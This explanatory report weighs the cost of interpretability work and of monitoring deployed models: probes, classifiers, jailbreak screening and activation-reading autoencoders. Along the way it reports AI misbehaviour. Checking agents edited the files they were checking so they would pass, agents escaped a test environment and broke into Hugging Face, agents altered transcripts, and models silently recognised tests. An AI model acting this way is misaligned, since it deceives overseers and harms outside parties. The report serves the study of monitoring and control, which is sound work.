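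Results on research tasks are weaker. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to find ways of training a language model faster, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimates, very roughly, that each 1 per cent takes people about $2,500 worth of work. On careful checking, METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents worked on questions from two unpublished studies. The studies' original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was worth publishing and ignored explicit instructions, including a length limit.

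Explaining a circuit falls between software tasks with clear-cut answers and open-ended research, because an intervention can test part of the explanation but no test confirms all of it. The circuit trials used older models than the best now available, so newer agents probably make fewer mistakes.

### The checking bottleneck

Running an agent is cheap compared with paying a researcher. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tested agents on scientific discovery, and 51 of 180 attempts succeeded, but even with GPT-6 Astra a success cost $14.63. METR values a researcher's time at $150 an hour in the study of training speed that The Decoder describes. At that rate, a two-hour trace by a researcher costs $300. If an agent does everything except a 20-minute check, the check costs $50 and the agent perhaps $2, so a cheaper agent would reduce the total very little.

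In hours, the gain is two hours divided by 20 minutes, or sixfold. It is smaller if some of the agent's accounts are wrong, since people spend time checking those too:

gain = (time by hand × share of accounts that are right) ÷ time per check

The table applies this to a trace that takes two hours by hand. A value below 1 means the agent takes up more of people's time than it saves.

| Time per check | All accounts right | Three in four right | Half right |
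|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.2 hours | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The method fails on some prompts whether a person or an agent applies it. If it fails on three in four, people must check four of the agent's accounts for each success, which takes 80 minutes. Analysts working by hand need about eight hours per success if they spend two hours on every failure, so using agents still reduces human time sixfold. If analysts can abandon a hopeless graph after ten minutes, they need 2.5 hours per success, and the reduction is less than twofold.

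The 20 minutes is an assumption, but the 2.2 hours in the last row is a measured average per project from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). Three experts checked 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. They used a checklist, reran the code and tested whether the findings held in new settings. A single graph should take less time to check because it is much less work than a project, but none of these trials measured how much less.

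### Whether software can do the checking

Bai and colleagues also built an agent to do the same checks. It usually took under 30 minutes to check a project done by an agent and about an hour to check one done by a person. The experts found 87 problems, and the agent found 67 of those and 51 others. In one project, it discovered that another agent had calculated a result from only the first 20 examples without disclosing this. In another, a report said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

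The checking agent agreed with the experts on over 80 per cent of checklist items when it could see and run the code, but on only about 45 per cent when it could do neither. Early versions sometimes edited the files they were checking so that the files would pass, despite instructions not to, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict the agent's access.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many problems both the agent and the experts missed. The agent found 77 per cent of the problems the experts found. If it also found 77 per cent of all problems, its 118 findings imply a total of about 153, of which both missed about 15. This assumes that every reported problem was real, and that problems the experts missed were no harder for the agent to find. If some problems are hard for both to find, they missed more than 15.

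The same difficulty arises when one language model checks another. Suppose an agent writes 100 accounts, 20 of them wrong, and a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors without rejecting anything correct. It accepts four wrong accounts, which are 5 per cent of all the accounts it accepts. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a misconception the checker shares, so it catches none of those but still catches 80 per cent of the rest. It then accepts 12 wrong accounts, or 13 per cent. A second checker with the same misconception would still leave about ten wrong accounts.

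Models share some knowledge and biases. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge Claude's explanations, and GPT-5, like Claude, showed signs of having memorised the indirect-object circuit. Khan and colleagues worried that models favour their own writing, so they used judges from two companies and kept the lower score. Goodfire has also used one company's model to review another's work, and GPT-5 found a mistake in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Models from different companies may still have learned the same wrong idea from the same papers.

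Intervention tests avoid this problem because their results come from the model under study. They need little computing, and software can run thousands of them, but someone has to choose a test that could prove the explanation wrong. In the model that tracks the fraction of "x" tokens, HyVE's explanation was that an attention head gathers information mainly from the "x" positions. The head actually attends equally to all earlier positions. HyVE's proposed test was to disable the head and check whether the fraction came out wrong, but that would happen under either explanation.

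Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no written prediction. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score, from −1 to 1, how well a grouping puts similar heads together. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and the experts' scored 0.02 to 0.21. Because the agent's results varied a lot from run to run, the test can help choose the best of several attempts. It can't show whether the description of a group is correct.

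People could also check a random sample and leave the rest to software. Checking 50 of 1,000 accounts at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to trace them all by hand. If all 50 are right, the error rate for the whole set is probably below 6 per cent. Sampling works for broad surveys, such as the search through Wikipedia graphs. It gives much less assurance about any single account, so a person would still have to fully check an important one, such as an explanation of why a model behaved dangerously.

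As a rule of thumb, if tracing a short prompt by hand takes two hours and checking an agent's account takes 20 minutes, the agent lets an analyst explain four to five times as many prompts. This assumes that 63 to 83 per cent of the agent's accounts are right, as with the three commercial models on small artificial circuits. Even if every account were right, the analyst could explain at most six times as many prompts, however cheap the agent became. Running the agent costs between 5 cents and $2 per graph or small circuit. The gain shrinks in proportion as checks take longer, and it disappears if they take as long as the checks of whole projects.

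## What laboratories use on deployed models, and what they have concluded about cost

Someone with a particular question about a model can reasonably take 20 minutes to check an explanation. A company that serves a model to the public also wants to check replies that no employee will read, and it must do so without adding much to the computing each reply takes. That requirement has favoured the linear probe, the simplest method available.

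### Probes and classifiers in production

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes two FLOPs per number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work through an example for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A probe that reads every layer needs:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 FLOPs per token

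The model's own forward pass needs about 2 × 27 billion, or 54 billion. The table compares this with other ways of monitoring the same model.

| Monitor | FLOPs per token | Relative to the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 8,192 | 1 in 6.6 million |
| Probe on all 46 layers | 377,000 | 1 in 143,000 |
| Finding the active features of one SAE with 131,072 features | 1.1 billion | 2% |
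| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |
| Second copy of the model | 54 billion | 100% |

(The released Gemma 3 27B is deeper and wider than the example assumes, with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. That would raise the all-layer figure to about 667,000, which is still negligible.)

Probes also use a smaller share of the compute as models grow wider, because a probe's compute is proportional to width × depth and the model's is proportional to width² × depth.

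Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used two separate language models, one to screen users' requests and one to screen replies. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that summarises how laboratories screen their traffic, the earlier version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

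In the newer version, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. They compared four designs, measuring the computing each used against their own build of the older system.

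| Design | Computing | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if flagged | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if flagged | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Nearly all the remaining computing goes on the classifier. The newer classifier would score about 50 on this scale if it ran on all traffic, since it needs a third of the computing of the one in the second row. Running it on 5.5 per cent of traffic reduces that to about 2.8. If the older system adds 23.7 per cent to the model's computing, a system that needs 3.5 per cent as much adds about 0.8 per cent. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

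The saving is clear, but it is unclear whether security improved. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the last design and five in 569,000 on the one before it. At the earlier rate, they would have found between one and two serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts.

An overhead of 1 per cent also adds up over time. On a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 GPUs, it would constantly occupy 1,000 of them. Every five days, those GPUs would use 120,000 GPU-hours, as much as it takes to train a Haiku-sized dictionary for a model like Gemma 2 9B.

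Counting only FLOPs understates the advantage of probes, because a separate classifier must also keep its own weights in memory and process the text again. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares small classifiers attached to the serving model with separate guard models that run before it. The slowest attached classifier was more than twice as fast as the fastest setup with a guard model. The setups with attached classifiers used 6.5 to 7 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 8 to 22.8 gigabytes for those with a guard model.

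Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts their cost at less than a ten-thousandth of having a language model classify each prompt. The engineers had the most trouble with long prompts. For example, a prompt might have 900,000 tokens, 90 of which ask for an attack. If the probe scores each of those 90 at 10 and every other token at −1, the average is −0.999 and the prompt looks harmless. Using the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens instead gives a score of 10.

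The next table shows how much this matters. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 6.2% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 2.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
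| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 2.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

Taking the maximum score can cause false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for a stray high score. One probe that did this raised false alarms on 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts solves the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The window design solves it without that added expense.

Passing only the uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced less error than using Flash for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which computes more complex terms only when the simple ones leave the answer uncertain. Neither refinement makes probes secure against determined attackers, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks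 that adapt to the defence.

### Monitors that read text

OpenAI does much of its monitoring on text instead of activations. *Exstill* describes a system in which smaller classifiers select content for a reasoning model to check against safety policies. OpenAI also monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and says this takes significant computing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three ways to find out whether a model behaves as intended, all based on what the model does: fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

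Text was also the main evidence in the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The word "activation" doesn't appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators couldn't run the main model again, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Attribution graphs and patching both need the model, so a laboratory that wants to investigate an incident this way has to keep the model available or save activations in advance.

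OpenAI says its text monitor, which wasn't running, would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in. That favours monitoring text, the cheaper method, as long as the text is accurate and complete. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The text may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

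### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to read activations that doesn't require an analyst to interpret features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into a short passage of text. Training it involves three copies of the same language model:

1. Run the first copy, which stays fixed, on some text and record an activation *h* from one layer past the middle.
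2. Give *h* to the second copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to the third copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The quantity that both try to reduce is the squared distance between the two activations:

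error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the verbalizer writes nonsense if training begins from plain copies of the model. They therefore first trained it on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructor then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80 per cent. The improvement is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

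According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. If it writes 300 tokens per reading and is as large as the model under study, reading one activation takes about as much computing as writing 300 tokens of ordinary output. The verbalizer would have to write 300,000 tokens to read every token of a 1,000-token reply. A company that limited this monitoring to 1 per cent of its computing could read one token in 30,000, or about one token for every 30 replies of that length. The proportion stays the same for larger models, because the verbalizer grows with them.

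Anthropic therefore uses NLAs for audits, where a few hundred readings may be enough. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readings suggested that the model had inferred, well before it wrote any Russian, that this was the user's first language. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

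NLAs also produced evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. In a trial of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA readings showed signs 16 per cent of the time that it recognised the test, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. Nobody can check these percentages against what the model actually represented, so the contrast between tests and ordinary use is better evidence than any single figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making a test more realistic lowered its figure.

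A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to identify the motive. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with NLAs, without access to the training data, and in less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. An auditor with NLAs would still need seven or eight attempts, on average, for each success, and someone would have to work out which attempt was right.

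Anthropic reported these results about its own method, and its checks exposed several weaknesses. The descriptions sometimes include invented details. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. An analyst can catch that error by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. In another test, researchers edited a description to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the edited description back into an activation, and added the difference to the model. The model's rhyme changed only about half the time.

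Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they read for recurring themes. This practice makes NLAs more reliable, but it multiplies the number of readings.

Other methods turn activations into words with less compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which uses one fixed linear map per layer to show which concepts the model represents at that point. The lens needs no second language model to write the result, but it produces a list of words, and the analyst has to work out how they fit together.

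### How many replies people could trace

Imagine a service that answers a billion messages a day, and a company that wants people to trace one reply in a million. (The billion is a round number for illustration, and the results below scale in proportion to it.) That is 1,000 replies a day. At the eight hours estimated earlier for each successful explanation, tracing them takes 8,000 hours. An analyst who works 2,000 hours a year averages about 5.5 hours per calendar day, so:

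8,000 hours a day ÷ 5.5 hours per analyst ≈ 1,460 analysts

The earlier range of 1.5 to 12 hours implies between about 270 and 2,200 analysts. At $150 an hour, the central estimate costs $1.2 million a day. If AI agents do the tracing and people only check the results, the number of analysts falls to around 300 or 350.

Even this would explain only one token in each reply. Tracing ten would take nearly 15,000 people working by hand.

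Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare events. Suppose one reply in ten million is dangerous, which would mean 100 a day. Sampling one reply in a million would include a dangerous one about once every 27 years. The company would do far better to use a probe to select replies for examination. But if the probe flagged 0.05 per cent of messages, the rate at which Anthropic's system would have refused queries, there would be 500,000 cases a day. Tracing them all by hand would take about 730,000 analysts, so software would still have to handle nearly all of them.

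Laboratories also run many agents internally. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August 2026. At eight hours per decision, explaining one decision by each agent would take 240,000 hours, or 120 person-years.

### How much fits between releases

Frequent releases leave little time to study each model in detail. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post critical of Anthropic, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Those dates are 48 days, or 34 working days, apart.

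The post also describes two waiting periods. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The table assumes an eight-hour working day and uses the earlier estimate that AI agents let an analyst explain four to five times as many prompts.

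| Period | Working days | Explanations by one analyst, with range | Twenty analysts with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 10 | 10 (7 to 53) | 800 to 1,000 |
| 22 September to 9 November | 34 | 34 (23 to 181) | 2,700 to 3,400 |
| 60-day wait | 43 | 43 (29 to 229) | 3,400 to 4,300 |
| 90-day wait | 64 | 64 (43 to 341) | 5,100 to 6,400 |

A thousand explanations would be a hundred times as many as the ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If they came from a random sample of prompts and revealed no faults, the team could be fairly confident that faults affect fewer than 0.3 per cent of such prompts. But the method gives a satisfying account of only about one prompt in four, so the team would learn little about the others. It would also almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million replies.

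The table also assumes that a feature dictionary is ready on the first day. If the 120,000 GPU-hours for a Haiku-sized dictionary rise 100-fold for a model ten times the size of Gemma 2 9B, a laboratory would need about 36,000 H100s to finish the dictionary within 14 days. It could avoid much of the delay by starting on a nearly finished version of the model, or by adapting a dictionary from another version with the same base model.

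Anthropic makes staff wait 14 days before they use a model to build the next one, a rule it calls an experiment. Safety research is exempt, so analysts get a head start on studying the model. They don't have to finish explaining it in that time and can keep working on it afterwards.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) says the team now tries to solve safety problems directly, chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. The team no longer counts an elegant account of a mechanism as success unless it helps with a task that has a checkable result. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on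 today's important behaviours", meaning those involving large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

One of Neel Nanda's main examples, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown signs of recognising that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to trust. The researchers needed a direction in activation space that represented this recognition, and they could get one by subtraction:

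direction = activation on one prompt − activation on a contrasting prompt

Finding the direction takes two runs of the model. Pushing activations along the direction or away from it then adds almost no computing per token. Researchers could have looked for the same direction with a feature dictionary, but training one can take thousands of GPU-hours or more. The example is persuasive evidence that this method takes less computing, but it is a single case, and it was easy to set up because the auditors already knew what they were looking for.

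Disappointing results were another reason for the move away from dictionaries. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's account from September 2026, says that different teams produced different feature maps of the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any text with a religious or awe-inspiring tone. When researchers used the maps for practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well, a problem that cheaper computing wouldn't solve.

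Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

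Cost explains only part of this decision. Lindsey mostly emphasises the demand for interpretability work, including the need to find out why models have misbehaved and the fear that their written reasoning will reveal less. Both announcements are expert judgements about how a team can best use its time. They carry weight because these teams built many of the methods they now use less, but neither laboratory has published a calculation showing that full reverse engineering is too costly.

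The change also affects a target set by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an April 2025 essay, he argued that interpretability lagged behind AI and had to advance quickly to mature in time. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the goal is to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In December 2026 that goal remains unmet. An auditor with Anthropic's newest tools finds one planted motive in about one in seven attempts, and the company's own team won't rely mainly on those tools. The goal is also hard to test, because nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems the tools detect without a full list of those problems, and no such list exists. Most of the progress since the essay has been in finding signs of particular problems.

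### What cheap detectors miss

The best argument for continuing with full reverse engineering is that a probe detects only what someone thought to look for. Engineers train each probe on examples of a known problem, such as certain weapons for Anthropic's probe and cyberattacks for Google DeepMind's. Neither probe would detect that a model was putting chocolate in every recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that language models trained to answer questions about activations have a related limit, because their training data can include only cases where researchers already know the answer.

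NLAs reduce this problem because their training doesn't require anyone to list the concepts in advance. With the Russian replies, for example, the readings gave researchers a possible explanation that they could then trace to the training data. But people had already noticed the replies and knew which conversations to examine. When a fault has no visible symptoms, somebody has to choose which activations to read, and they can read only a tiny fraction because each reading takes hundreds of tokens.

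Researchers can use a full account of a mechanism to predict failures nobody has seen, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit. A probe trained on past mistakes would have had no examples of the failure they predicted. Full accounts might also require fewer resources if Cammarata is right that researchers can skip the dictionary.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on Cammarata's essay. His figure is a judgement, since there is no agreed way to measure the share.

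A team that needs results within 18 months will nearly always choose probes over a programme that is still so far from its goal. That choice is little evidence of what the programme could achieve over ten years. But if every laboratory plans over the same short period, the research most likely to reveal unexpected problems will depend on companies such as Goodfire and on non-profits, which may not have access to the largest models.

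As a rule of thumb, running a probe on every token and a classifier on suspicious cases adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run a large model. The probe alone adds about 0.001 per cent, and its share falls as models get wider. Reading an activation with an NLA takes as much computing as writing hundreds of tokens, at any model size, so the same 1 per cent is enough to read roughly one token in 30,000. An analyst tracing by hand can explain about ten short prompts in 14 days (range 7 to 53) if a feature dictionary already exists. The 1 per cent figure comes from one company and one kind of misuse, and monitoring for more kinds would raise it if more traffic then needed the classifier.
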